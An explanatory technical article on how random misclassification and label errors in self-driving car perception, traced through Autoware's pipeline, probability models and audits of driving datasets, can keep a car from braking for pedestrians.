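# Random misclassification in self-driving car perception and the failure of collision avoidance

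## How a self-driving car classifies objects and decides to brake

A self-driving car's software steers, accelerates and brakes without a human driver, at least on some roads and in some conditions. One part of the software, the perception system, turns readings from cameras and other sensors into a list of nearby objects, each with a position, a size and a class, such as car, cyclist or pedestrian. Another part, the planner, uses this list to choose the car's path, speed and braking. If a pedestrian on the road is missing from the list or listed under the wrong class, the planner may not brake.

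Random misclassification occurs when a car's perception system assigns an object any class but the right one, with no particular wrong class intended. A pedestrian might be classified as a bicycle one moment and a pole the next. Errors in the training examples, corrupted data, fog, a failing camera or a deliberate attack can cause this. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle vision, cites the Uber vehicle that struck a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in its discussion of how little robustness vision models have.

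Automatic braking for pedestrians is older than self-driving, and many ordinary cars have it. It acts when a collision is close and the driver can no longer avoid it. *Pedestrian Behavior Prediction* (2020) reports that such systems usually forecast 1 to 2 seconds ahead, typically with simple models of motion. A self-driving car also has to handle everyday situations, such as giving way at a crossing, well before anyone is in danger. The type of object matters more in these situations, because the car should drive differently near a person at the kerb than near a post.

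### One pedestrian, from sensor to brakes

Suppose a woman walks towards a crossing while a car approaches at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). Autoware, an open-source driving system, has public documentation detailed enough to trace how its software would classify her and decide whether to brake. Other systems have different settings and sometimes a different design, so the numbers below describe only Autoware.

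First, cameras record images, lidar measures distances with laser pulses to produce a cloud of points, and radar measures distance and speed. At this stage, the woman appears in the data as a patch of pixels and a few dozen points, which the car has not yet classified.

A detector, nearly always a neural network, then searches the data for objects. For each one it reports a box, a class and a confidence score, and the software discards detections below a set confidence threshold. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that the usual scores are not probabilities of being right, because they assume a fixed set of classes and not every object on the road belongs to one of them. They give the example of a detector trained before electric scooters became common, which would generally classify a scooter rider as a pedestrian.

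Next the software combines the sensors' detections, a step called fusion. Autoware's *multi_object_tracker* accepts up to 12 streams of detections, including lidar, radar and camera-lidar combinations. Each stream has its own settings for whether the tracker relies on its estimates of an object's class, size and existence. A radar that locates the woman well but classifies her badly can therefore still contribute her position.

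The tracker links detections over time into one moving object with an identity and a speed. An object's class determines which motion model the tracker uses, since people and trucks move differently, and which detections can join which track. In Autoware's default settings, cars, trucks, buses and trailers form one group, motorcycles, bicycles and pedestrians form another, and "unknown" forms a third. If the detector briefly classifies a pedestrian as a bicycle, her track continues, and Autoware runs its pedestrian and bicycle models side by side to handle this case. If the detector classifies her as a car, that detection cannot join her track. It may start a new track, with no history from which to estimate speed, while the old one continues without new detections for a default lifetime of 1 second.

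The car then predicts each object's path. According to the documentation of Autoware's prediction module, *map_based_prediction*, its required inputs include the object's label, its position and a map of the road. Researchers are still studying how much prediction should depend on class. *Road User Specific Trajectory Prediction in Mixed Traffic Using Map Data* (Boekema, Moustafa and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether typical components of prediction, such as the motion model, should differ for each kind of road user.

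Autoware's *Crosswalk* module decides whether to plan a stop by comparing how long the car and the pedestrian will each take to reach the point where their paths cross. If the car is 30 metres from that point and the pedestrian, walking at 1.4 metres per second, is 4.2 metres from it, both will take 3 seconds, so the module puts a stop point in the car's path. If one would pass well before the other, it plans no stop. The module has switches for pedestrians, bicycles, motorcycles and unknown objects but none for cars, so it does not count a pedestrian labelled "car" as someone using the crossing.

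Away from crossings, Autoware uses a separate module called *Road User Stop*, if the operator has turned it on. The module checks for road users within 1 metre of the car's planned path and by default plans a stop 5 metres short of them. Its default settings include pedestrians and bicycles but not motorcycles or unknown objects. The developers warn that the module may fail to stop the car if an object is misclassified or if the tracker loses it for long. A misclassified object may still trigger a stop through Autoware's general module for static obstacles near the path, although that module also selects obstacles by type and applies a separate sideways margin to unknown ones.

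In the last step, the car turns the planner's stop point into a braking command, within limits. According to Autoware's documentation, an earlier version of its obstacle module cancelled a planned stop if it would have needed emergency-level braking. A correct classification that arrives late can thus help the planner little more than a wrong one.

For such cases there is a last layer that can do without classes. TIER IV's *Autonomous Emergency Braking (AEB)* describes a module that can work directly from lidar points. It forecasts the car's own path, keeps the points close to that path, discards small clusters as noise and takes the nearest remaining point as the obstacle. For an obstacle that stands still, it signals an emergency stop when the distance falls below

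d = v·t + v²/(2a) + offset,

where v is the car's speed, t its response time and a its deceleration. With the default values (1 second, 3 metres per second squared, and an offset of 2 metres) a car at 10 metres per second has a threshold of 28.7 metres. But the default forecast of the car's path reaches only 1.5 seconds ahead, or about 15 metres at this speed, and points beyond it do not enter the check. Braking at 3 metres per second squared takes 16.7 metres. On those figures the car would still hit a standing pedestrian, at roughly 3 metres per second or somewhat more. Real emergency braking has its own setting and can be harder, and TIER IV acknowledges the trade-off: a longer reach and stronger braking avoid more collisions and also cause more needless stops. Nor can one assume that the layer is running. In a reply to felixf4xu, in *How to simulate the AEB function from autonomous_emergency_braking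 package*, a forum thread, another user wrote that the module is usually off by default; the thread dates from 2024 or earlier, and the default may have changed.

### How a detector learns its classes

A self-driving car's classifier learns what a pedestrian looks like from labelled recordings, not hand-written rules. Engineers collect the recordings, and people, often helped by software, label each object by drawing a box around it and giving it a class. cvlibs' *Object Tracking Evaluation (2D bounding-boxes)* describes two rounds of labelling for KITTI, a widely used driving dataset. Hired annotators first drew three-dimensional boxes in the lidar data. A single box of fixed size often fitted a walking person badly, so workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, then marked each object's left and right edges. The annotators labelled eight classes, but the benchmark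 scores only cars and pedestrians because the other six had too few examples.

During training, the network predicts a class for each labelled object, a formula called the loss measures how far the prediction is from the label, and an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce the loss. This process repeats over the whole dataset many times. The standard loss for classes, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the score that the network gave to the labelled class. If the network gives a woman in an image 0.9 for "pedestrian" and 0.1 for "pole", and the label is "pedestrian", the loss is 0.11 and the correction is small. If an annotator has typed "pole" by mistake, the loss is 2.30, and the correction is much larger and in the wrong direction. One such label among thousands of good ones will seldom matter. Abrecht and colleagues mainly warn that low-quality or wrong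 labels can build systematic errors into the model, although they allow that a little label noise, meaning errors in the annotations, may help a network to generalise.

The loss also doesn't account for danger. Abrecht and colleagues observe that cross-entropy treats mistaking a bus for a truck the same as mistaking a person for road surface, though only the second error is likely to kill anyone. Developers can give dangerous errors more weight, but they have to decide which errors are dangerous.

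### Wrong class, missed detection, false detection

Detectors fail in three basic ways. They can find an object but give it the wrong class, miss a real object (a missed detection, or false negative), or report an object that does not exist (a false detection, or false positive).

Under Autoware's settings, the effect of misclassifying a pedestrian depends on the wrong label. If she is labeled "bicycle", she keeps her track, and the Road User Stop module still stops the car for her. If she is labeled "motorcycle", she also keeps her track, but by default that module ignores her. If she is labeled "car", she may lose her track, and the system may also stop treating her as someone using the crossing. Some errors are harmless. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of a network that mistakes an unfamiliar sign ordering a stop for a different sign that also orders a stop, so the car stops anyway.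 They describe how errors lead to danger using the terms of ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards in vehicles that have no broken parts. A road condition triggers a weakness in the network, the network's output is then wrong, and the wrong output may or may not lead to hazardous driving.

A car is less likely to brake by luck after a missed detection than after a misclassification. Autoware does not slow the car for a crossing when it detects no target object nearby, unless the map or a separate function for blocked views requires it to. The distinction between misclassification and missed detection is not sharp, however. A detector misses a pedestrian if it classifies her correctly but with confidence just below the threshold, or if it classifies her as road. Detections can also flicker in video, which makes objects harder to track. Abrecht and colleagues note that an object may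 appear only sporadically over a short sequence, or with wildly varying confidence, although the scene has hardly changed.

False detections mostly cause unnecessary braking, which can be dangerous when another car is close behind. Autoware's developers report that perception sometimes mistakes a tree or a pole for a pedestrian, and that the car then stops suddenly at the crossing. They offer a setting that ignores newly detected, stationary objects around crossings with traffic lights, but it would also ignore a real person who is standing there and has only just been detected.

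### Random misclassification as a security term

Security engineers use "random misclassification" in a narrower sense. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, a Microsoft guide (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, November 2019), defines it as an attack that succeeds if the model assigns any class other than the true one. The attacker generally adds random noise to the data that the model is about to classify. The guide covers attacks on training data separately, under data poisoning.

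| Attack in the guide | What the attacker alters | What the attacker wants | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted misclassification | Input to the finished model | One chosen wrong class | Critical |
| Random misclassification | Input to the finished model | Any wrong class | Important |
| Targeted data poisoning | Training data | Errors on chosen examples | Critical |
| Indiscriminate data poisoning | Training data | A dataset of ruined quality | Important |

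Attacks in which someone controls the result get the higher rating. Marshall and colleagues compare targeted misclassification to remotely taking over a computer, and random misclassification to a temporary denial of service. That ranking makes sense for office software but applies only partly to a car. An attacker who chooses the moment and the wrong class can do more harm than noise, which usually causes errors when nothing is at stake. But if the software loses track of a pedestrian at a critical moment, the pedestrian is in equal danger either way. The same guide treats any scenario that could physically harm users as a catastrophic risk, whatever the attack's rating. The table shows the 2019 ratings; Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) later extended the company's severity scheme.

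None of these ratings covers accidents. The companion guide for sorting security reports, also by Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), covers only malicious behaviour. Yet a tired annotator who clicks the wrong class can produce a dataset much like one that an attacker has poisoned indiscriminately, and a wet lens can blur an image as an attacker's noise would. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O’Brien and colleagues, 2019), the taxonomy on which both guides are based, does list "common corruption" as an unintended failure, in which fog, noise or a change of brightness or contrast degrades image recognition.

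### Where the errors enter

Errors of this kind can enter at three points, and the point of entry determines how long they last and who can find them.

Labelling errors occur when people or labelling software annotate a sound image with the wrong class or box. Training on these labels builds the errors into the model's parameters, so whatever the network learns from them affects every car that runs the model. Detectors are also tested against labels, and Abrecht and colleagues warn that wrong labels can therefore make a detector look better or worse than it is.

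Stored training data can also be corrupted even when the labels are correct. A disk fault may damage image files, a processing error may pair a lidar scan with the wrong camera frame, or an intruder may alter the records. The network then learns to associate correct labels with faulty sensor data. As with wrong labels, the problem persists until someone finds and removes the bad records and retrains the model.

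The live data reaching a car on the road can be corrupted even when the car's model is sound. Fog, glare, a loose cable or an attacker can spoil the input, and the errors can end when the disturbance does. Retraining on cleaner labels would not fix a loose cable. Microsoft's category of random misclassification belongs with corrupted live data, while its category of indiscriminate poisoning belongs with corrupted training data. Gupta and Passerone similarly distinguish attacks on data from attacks on input, and add attacks on the model itself. In one of their examples of bad input, researchers used only a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and the classifier took it for an 80 km/h sign.

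### End-to-end networks

The description so far assumes separate components that pass explicit objects to one another. In an end-to-end design, one network learns to turn sensor data into a driving path, or into steering and braking commands, and need not identify any object along the way. Developers are moving in that direction, though it is hard to establish how far production cars have gone. *Building Towards End-to-End Machine Learning Autonomy* (Sun, 2025), published in December 2025 by the robotaxi developer Motional and written by one of its engineers, presents a single, unified model for tracking as a step towards such a system. Sun still calls multi-object tracking, in which each object has an identity, a fundamental component. A survey by Gupta and Passerone (2026) likewise describes a staged pipeline that passes structured perception outputs to planning and control. One company's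 account and one survey cannot show what share of cars on the road use a staged pipeline.

If a system passes no object class from one part to the next, there is no label to compare with the truth, and "misclassification" no longer has its usual meaning. The network may still respond to a pedestrian as it would to a pole, but the error then appears only as a planned path that does not slow down. In some designs, engineers train the network to report objects as a side output, which gives a partial view of its internal processing. This output is weaker evidence than it seems, because the planned path may not depend on it. The network could identify a pedestrian correctly and still plan to drive on, or misidentify her and brake. If the network learns from recorded human driving, the driver's path is the training label, so a driver who failed to yield supplies a wrong label.

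## Theory: when random errors average out and when they prevent braking

A wrong label shifts a network's scores in the wrong direction, but thousands of wrong labels can shift them in different directions and largely cancel out. Probability theory shows when this happens and how errors that remain after training can keep a car from braking. The simplest calculations assume an ideal network whose scores match the proportions in its training labels, which real networks only approximate.

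### Symmetric noise lowers confidence

Suppose a detector sorts image patches into four classes: pedestrian, cyclist, car and background. Some patches are ambiguous. Let p be the share of patches with a given appearance that show a pedestrian. With correct labels, an ideal learner gives every patch with that appearance a pedestrian score of p.

Now suppose annotators mislabel a share η of all patches and are equally likely to pick each of the wrong classes (symmetric noise). With K classes, a patch can receive the label "pedestrian" in two ways. It may show a pedestrian and have the right label, with probability (1 − η)p, or it may show something else and have "pedestrian" as its wrong label, with probability (1 − p)η/(K − 1). The sum is the score that the network learns:

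q = (1 − ηK/(K − 1))·p + η/(K − 1).

With four classes and 30% noise, this becomes q = 0.6p + 0.1. A patch with p = 0.6 now scores 0.46. If the other 0.4 all belonged to background, background now scores 0.34, so "pedestrian" is still the top class. But software with a confidence threshold of 0.5 discards the detection, because a patch now needs a p of at least 0.67 to pass.

*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that the most probable class stays the same as long as η is below (K − 1)/K, because the multiplier of p is then positive and the classes keep their order. With four classes the limit is 75%, the point at which the labels carry no information. Below the limit, given unlimited data, a suitable network trained on noisy labels makes as few errors as one trained on clean labels. The proof covers only the ranking of the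 classes, but a detector with a threshold also depends on the score. A developer who knew the noise rate could recover the original decisions by lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4, but developers seldom know that rate.

The guarantee is weaker for pair noise, where annotators always replace a class with the same other class. Suppose a patch has a 60% chance of showing a pedestrian and a 30% chance of showing a cyclist, and annotators label 30% of pedestrians as cyclists. The pedestrian score falls to 0.42 and the cyclist score rises to 0.48, so the top class changes even though most pedestrians are still labeled correctly. *Normalized Loss Functions for Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) proves that certain loss functions tolerate such noise as long as correct labels generally remain the majority of each class. But the proof assumes some classifier could achieve zero loss on clean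 labels, which rules out ambiguous patches like this one.

### Missing labels turn pedestrians into background

If an annotator overlooks a pedestrian, the detector still trains on that part of the image. Yang, Liang and Carin (2020) explain in *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem* that the standard loss treats every region without a box as background. The detector is therefore trained to classify the unlabelled pedestrian as background. This amounts to pair noise in which the replacement class is always background.

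If annotators leave a share m of pedestrians unlabelled, at random, the learned pedestrian score is (1 − m)p. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, proved this relation for classifiers trained on an incomplete set of positive examples. The lost part of the score, mp, goes to background. For a patch that has a 60% chance of showing a pedestrian and a 40% chance of showing background, the scores are:

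| Training labels | Pedestrian score | Background score |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 30% symmetric noise, four classes | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| 30% of pedestrians unlabelled | 0.42 | 0.58 |

The pedestrian scores in the last two rows are close, but missing labels also make background the top class. If annotators miss a fraction m of pedestrians, even an unmistakable pedestrian cannot score above 1 − m. If they miss half, the pedestrian scores 0.5 and ties with background. Symmetric noise of 50% would also reduce the pedestrian score to 0.5, but no other class would score above 0.17.

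Elkan and Noto point out that labels missing at random do not change the order of the examples, so the patch most likely to show a pedestrian still has the highest pedestrian score. Average precision depends on how a detector ranks its detections, not on the size of the scores. In the ideal case, a detector could therefore keep its average precision in testing while a fixed threshold discarded many more pedestrians. Scaling the threshold along with the scores, from 0.5 to 0.5(1 − m), corrects this.

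That remedy depends on annotators overlooking all pedestrians equally often. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) states the condition that a positive example's chance of being labelled must not depend on its attributes. Annotators of street scenes are unlikely to meet it, since a distant or half-hidden person is easier to overlook. Suppose they miss 10% of pedestrians in plain view and 60% of those half hidden by parked cars. A network trained on their labels would then score a pedestrian in plain view 0.9 and a half-hidden one 0.4, even if a perfectly trained network would recognise both with certainty. The half-hidden pedestrian is also more likely to step out at short range, but a threshold low enough to detect that person would let through many false detections elsewhere.

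A developer also cannot work out m from the labels alone. The same 2018 paper notes that few labels may mean either that the class is rare or that annotators missed many examples, so someone has to look at the images again. Yang and colleagues found that, for the same number of labelled boxes, labelling fewer images completely produced better detectors than labelling more images incompletely. Training the detector to treat unlabelled regions as unknown, not as background, recovered part of the difference.

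### Rare classes suffer first

The result that the top class survives symmetric noise assumes unlimited data. With limited data, noise makes it harder to tell a good classifier from a bad one. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) explains why for two classes. Suppose one classifier is wrong 10% of the time and another 20%. If a fraction η = 20% of the labels are wrong, the classifiers will disagree with the labels 26% and 32% of the time. The better classifier still has the lower rate, but the gap shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2η, from 10 percentage points to 6.

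A smaller gap takes more examples to detect. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so a gap 0.6 times as wide needs 1/0.6², or about 2.8, times as many. The same factor applies to the four-class example with 30% noise, which also has a multiplier of 0.6.

*On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise* (2016) gives a formula that puts numbers on this for a simple majority vote between two classes. For the vote to fail with probability at most δ, it is enough to have

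n ≥ 2 ln(1/δ) / (ρ²(1 − 2η)²)

examples, where ρ is the margin of the majority in the clean data. With a margin of 20 percentage points and a 5% risk of failure, that is 150 examples with clean labels and 417 with 20% noise. The paper calls its bounds loose and says that fewer examples are enough in practice, so the ratio means more here than the totals.

A dataset with 100,000 labelled pedestrians can tolerate this loss, but one with 150 labelled wheelchair users may not, because at 30% noise those 150 labels are about as useful as 54 clean ones.

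Large networks also have difficulty with rare cases because they can memorise individual labels. Liu (2021), in *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, analysed a network that reproduces the mixture of labels it was trained on for each group of near-identical examples. If 30% of labels are wrong, a network trained on only one example of a certain kind has a 30% chance of learning the wrong class. With three examples, the chance that most of the labels are wrong is 22%, and with eleven it is 8%. Liu also found that two standard corrections for noisy labels improve on memorisation with high probability for common examples, but have a substantial chance of making predictions worse for rare ones. Rare examples may also have more wrong labels, since people find them harder to recognise.

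Common cases contribute more to average accuracy than rare ones because they come up more often, so Liu's results do not mean that rare cases account for most of the lost accuracy. For the same reason, a correction can improve the average score while the detector remains unreliable on wheelchair users.

### Random labels, fixed errors

Once a model has learned label errors in training, they no longer vary at random, because the same input produces the same output and nearly identical inputs usually produce similar outputs. A camera running at ten frames per second records five images of a pedestrian in half a second, and she looks much the same in all of them. If the network has learned to score her at 0.46, it may discard her in all five.

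This happens even when the label errors average out perfectly. The drop from 0.60 to 0.46 is the average effect of symmetric noise, and it applies to every patch with that appearance in every frame. By contrast, electronic noise in a camera sensor changes from frame to frame, so its effects can cancel out while the car is driving.

### Misses over several frames

Trackers can tolerate scattered errors by waiting for several detections. Suppose a tracker confirms a pedestrian once the detector has found her in at least 3 of 5 frames, and the detector misses 10% of pedestrians in each frame. The rule fails if there are three or more misses. If misses are independent, the probability is

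10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or about 0.9%. If they are fully correlated, meaning that the detector misses a given pedestrian either in every frame or in none, the rule fails 10% of the time. Reality probably lies in between: some pedestrians are hard to detect throughout, and others flicker. In every row of this table, the detector misses 10% of pedestrians in the average frame.

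| Pattern of misses | "3 in 5" fails | "6 in 11" fails |
|---|---|---|
| Independent in each frame | 0.9% | 0.03% |
| 5% of pedestrians always missed, the rest missed at random | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| 10% of pedestrians always missed | 10% | 10% |

Waiting for more frames almost eliminates independent misses but doesn't reduce permanent ones. It also takes time, and a car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 6 metres during six more frames. The same arithmetic applies to false detections, which is one reason to have such a rule. A phantom pedestrian that appears independently in 10% of frames will pass the "3 in 5" rule only 0.9% of the time, but a pole that the network always classifies as a pedestrian will pass every time.

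A second sensor helps if its errors are independent of the first's. For example, if a camera detector and a lidar detector each miss 10% of pedestrians independently, both miss the same pedestrian 1% of the time. But if developers trained both detectors on the same set of bounding boxes, a pedestrian the annotators overlooked was treated as background in both training sets, so the detectors may miss the same pedestrians much more often.

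A per-frame error rate is therefore of little use for predicting braking unless one also knows how long the errors last. For this reason, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues argue in *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) for treating errors as time series. When their simulated car followed another vehicle, the length of detection gaps affected collisions much more than the share of frames with a detection.

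### From missed detections to crashes

Researchers at Intel Labs and Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, have tried to calculate how often perception errors lead to crashes. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, start from the observation that most errors are harmless. Failing to detect the car ahead does not matter if it is pulling away. They count an error as relevant only if it changes the planner's decision about safety, and they multiply the rate of such errors by the probability that the car is in a situation where one would cause a collision:

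λ = λ₁·p₁ + λ₂·p₂.

Here λ is the rate of collisions, λ₁ the rate of errors that overstate the danger, such as false detections, and λ₂ the rate of errors that understate it, such as missed detections. The probabilities p₁ and p₂ are the chances of being in a situation where an error of the first or second type, respectively, would cause a crash. The mean time between failures, the MTBF of the title, is 1/λ. The model has no separate term for a wrong class, so a misclassification contributes to λ only through its effect on the planner.

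Oboril and colleagues applied the model to missed detections on German motorways. From 150 hours of drone recordings, they estimated how often a car is behind another that is braking, or is less than 5 seconds from hitting the one ahead. Weighted by speed, the result is 0.199, about a fifth of driving time. (The paper prints 0.176 in one place, but that is the value for the middle speed range.) Accident statistics suggest that human drivers on these roads have one crash with severe or fatal injuries per 130,000 hours. For a car to go a million hours between such crashes, its perception system could make at most 5 dangerous misses per million hours.

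They then tested a real detector, the academic lidar network PointPillars, on 1.4 hours of recordings published by the ride-hailing company Lyft. It had three dangerous misses totaling 17 frames, or 12.1 missed frames per hour (the paper misprints this as per second). Multiplying that rate by 0.199 implies a serious crash about every 0.4 hours. They stress that this is only an illustration and that a production system with several types of sensor should do far better.

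The multiplication is valid only if errors and dangerous situations are independent, and there are good reasons to doubt that they are. Darkness and heavy rain make objects harder to detect and can also leave drivers less time to react. But a vehicle close ahead is usually easier to detect than a distant one, which would make misses rarer when they matter most. Oboril and colleagues could not have found a correlation in either direction, because the misses came from one dataset and the traffic situations from another.

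The model assumes that misses are independent of danger. If a miss is instead three times as likely in a dangerous situation as at other times, the motorway crash rate is 2.1 times what the model predicts. If every miss happens in a dangerous situation, the rate is 5 times the prediction, which is the maximum because the model counts a fifth of driving time as dangerous. The assumption matters more for rarer dangers. If a pedestrian is crossing close ahead for only a thousandth of driving time, a correlation could in principle make the true rate up to 1,000 times the predicted one. The model does allow for separate error rates by speed, road type or light, and errors then need to be independent of danger only within each category. This is a reasonable defence if there is enough data for each category.

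Oboril and colleagues also treat every frame as a new situation. They acknowledge that one miss lasting 500 frames would count the same as 100 misses lasting 5 frames each, and they plan to add duration to the model. In the Lyft example, counting the three misses instead of the 17 frames lengthens the time between crashes from 0.4 to 2.3 hours. Even that may be too pessimistic, since a car that fails to detect the vehicle ahead for a fifth of a second can usually still brake. They did consider duration for false detections, and judged that one would have to last more than a second to have noticeable consequences in this traffic.

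### Missed detections in the control loop

A different approach builds the length of each miss into the model. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, studied adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. In their model, perception switches at random between detecting that car and missing it. The switching follows a Markov chain, so the chance of a switch depends only on the current state, not on how long that state has lasted. The model also includes random measurement noise.

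In the main example, the detector recovers from a miss at a rate of 4 per second, so a miss lasts 0.25 seconds on average. New misses begin at a rate of 0.5 per second while the car is detected, so the detector misses the car about 11% of the time. In a harder case meant to represent bad weather or poor light, new misses begin at 3 per second, and the detector misses the car about 43% of the time.

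During a miss, the controller cannot correct the distance. The gains that Yan and colleagues calculated make it ignore distance in that state and match the other car's speed, then correct the distance once detection returns. They proved that the average squared error in distance and speed stays bounded if there are positive definite matrices P(i), one for each state i of perception, such that

A(i)ᵀP(i) + P(i)A(i) + Σⱼ qᵢⱼP(j) < 0 for every i.

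The matrix A(i) describes how the errors change under the controller in state i, and qᵢⱼ is the rate of switching from state i to state j. Roughly, the condition is that a weighted measure of the error shrinks on average, after accounting for the chance that perception will switch states. In simulations of the hard case, their controller kept a stable distance, while three common alternatives did not.

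The result shows that a car can tolerate frequent misses if they are short. But a bound on the average squared error does not rule out a collision. Suppose the intended distance is 5 metres, as in the paper's example, and the average squared error in distance is 1 square metre. Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that the error reaches 5 metres at most 4% of the time. The true figure could be far lower, but this bound is too weak to show that a car meets a target of one crash per million hours.

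Yan and colleagues assume that the switching rates are known and fixed, and that measurement noise averages to zero. They list the unbiased noise as a limitation, along with the fixed rates, since weather, traffic and light can change how often a detector fails. They also assume that the self-driving car still has an estimate of relative speed during a miss, justifying this by supposing that the car ahead keeps a constant speed. A tracker might supply that estimate for a moment after losing a vehicle, but it has none for a pedestrian the detector has never found.

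Long misses are also very rare in the Markov chain. At a recovery rate of 4 per second, only 1.8% of misses last more than one second and 0.03% more than two. This may describe flicker fairly well, but it does not describe a learned error, which can last for as long as the object keeps the same appearance. If the detector never recognises an object, the recovery rate is zero, nothing corrects the error in distance, and no choice of gains for this controller can satisfy the stability condition.

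## Audits: how many labels in driving datasets are wrong

The calculations so far assumed values for η, the share of wrong labels, and m, the share of overlooked pedestrians. Researchers have tried to measure these shares in real driving data by auditing datasets, which means checking the existing labels against the images or lidar scans. Relabelling everything gives an error rate but takes a lot of time. Most auditors instead use software to flag suspicious labels and check only those, which gives a minimum number of errors but no rate.

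### Missing vehicles in the Lyft recordings

*Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) audited the public Lyft Level 5 dataset and a private one from the Toyota Research Institute. Commercial labelling firms had drawn three-dimensional boxes in both. The audit found errors in 32 of the 46 scenes (short recordings) in Lyft's validation set. For example, annotators had missed a truck within 25 metres of the recording car and moving cars within 20 metres.

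Even a low labeling error rate can produce errors in 70% of scenes. If each scene contained 100 objects and annotators missed 1.2% of them at random, about 70% of scenes would have at least one error. The actual rate in Lyft's data is unknown because there were too many errors for the team to count them all.

Kang and colleagues did make a full count in one 15-second scene from the private dataset. The annotators had missed 24 objects the whole time they were in view, and the team's tool, Fixy, found 18 of them. The team believes this is typical of the larger dataset, but a single scene is weak evidence for that.

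Fixy starts by running a lidar detector over the scene. It links overlapping boxes from frame to frame into tracks and matches them with the human labels. To find missing labels, it discards every track that includes a human label, along with tracks of only one or two detections. It then ranks the remaining tracks by how plausible they are as real objects, using the box volumes and speeds that it has learned to expect from existing labels. The paper gives the example of a truck detected in two frames, with volumes of 44.8 and 45.9 cubic metres and a speed of 2 metres per second. The likelihoods of these values are 0.37, 0.39 and 0.21, and the track's score is the average of their logarithms:

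(ln 0.37 + ln 0.39 + ln 0.21)/3 = −1.17.

If the second box's volume had a likelihood of 0.02 and the speed it implied had a likelihood of 0.01, the score would be −3.17. Fixy ranks the steady, truck-sized track first because it is probably a real truck that the annotators missed. To look for the detector's own errors, Fixy reverses the ranking and puts implausible tracks first. It found errors this way that the detector had reported with up to 95% confidence, which a confidence threshold would rarely remove.

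In the Lyft scenes with errors, 69% of Fixy's ten highest-ranked suspected errors were real. An earlier method based on hand-written rules reached 39% at best. Fixy also found a motorcycle that was close to the car but visible for less than a second between other vehicles. Both the labelling firm and Toyota's first audit had missed it.

### Every pedestrian in part of KITTI

In *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), Penquitt, Klees and colleagues from Osnabrück University and the firm Quality Match measured the rate of label errors for one class in one dataset, pedestrians in KITTI. They paid crowd workers to recheck the pedestrians in 1,497 images, which originally had 896 pedestrian labels.

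The workers first marked every human they could find. For each box, 11 workers then answered whether it showed a real human, and 11 answered what the person was doing. If they disagreed a lot, 11 more answered each question. The team calculated the probability that a box showed a pedestrian by multiplying the share who saw a human by the share who saw someone standing, walking or running. If 90% saw a human and 80% saw someone walking, the probability was 0.72. Experts checked 200 of the images and found that the new labels had missed about 0.5% of pedestrians.

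The number of errors in KITTI's original labels depends on which pedestrians one counts. The annotators marked some regions as "don't care" because they contain unlabeled objects, so it is debatable whether a missing pedestrian label there is an error.

| Minimum probability | Minimum height | "Don't care" regions | Overlooked | Badly fitting box | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40 pixels | Excluded | 42 | 87 | 13% |
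| 0.8 | 25 pixels | Excluded | 97 | 109 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 25 pixels | Excluded | 228 | 156 | 30% |
| 0.5 | None | Included | 683 | 179 | 49% |

The rate is the number of errors divided by the sum of errors and original labels. Penquitt and colleagues report rates from 18% (the second row, rounded down) to 49%, and use the third row, with 384 errors, as their default. These rates are probably somewhat too high, because a pedestrian with a badly fitting box can count both as an error and as one of the 896 original labels.

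Only the overlooked column matters for m, the share of pedestrians overlooked. In the default setting, the annotators missed 228 of about 1,124 pedestrians, or 20%. If they had missed all pedestrians equally often, an ideal detector's pedestrian score would be at most 0.8. But 137 of the 228 were less than 40 pixels high, so the misses were probably not spread evenly. The recheck also found 85 pedestrian labels on things that were not pedestrians.

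### Inspecting the training loss

Software can look for wrong labels by checking which ones still have a high loss after training. A network that has learned from many similar examples will usually predict the label they share, so an example labeled differently keeps a high loss.

*Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection* (Schubert, Kahl and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to two-stage detectors, which first propose regions that may contain an object and then classify them. The method runs the trained detector on the images to be audited and calculates the loss of every proposed box in both stages. It also adds the labels themselves as proposals, so that it checks a label even where the detector found nothing. It then sorts the boxes by total loss, and a person reviews those with the highest totals. A missing label produces a high loss in the first stage,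 because the detector finds an object where the image is labelled as background. A wrong class produces a high loss in the second stage, and a misplaced box raises the part of the loss that measures position.

Using loss to find wrong labels works best when the errors are random. Suppose annotators mislabel 30% of clearly visible pedestrians, spreading the errors evenly over three wrong classes. An ideal network trained on these labels gives a pedestrian a probability of 0.7 for "pedestrian" and 0.1 for each wrong class, so a correct label has a loss of 0.36 and a wrong one 2.30. If all the wrong labels are "cyclist", their loss is only 1.20, and if annotators label half of all pedestrians as cyclists, right and wrong labels have the same loss. Schubert and colleagues proved that loss separates right from wrong labels under certain conditions, including that errors are spread evenly over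 the wrong classes.

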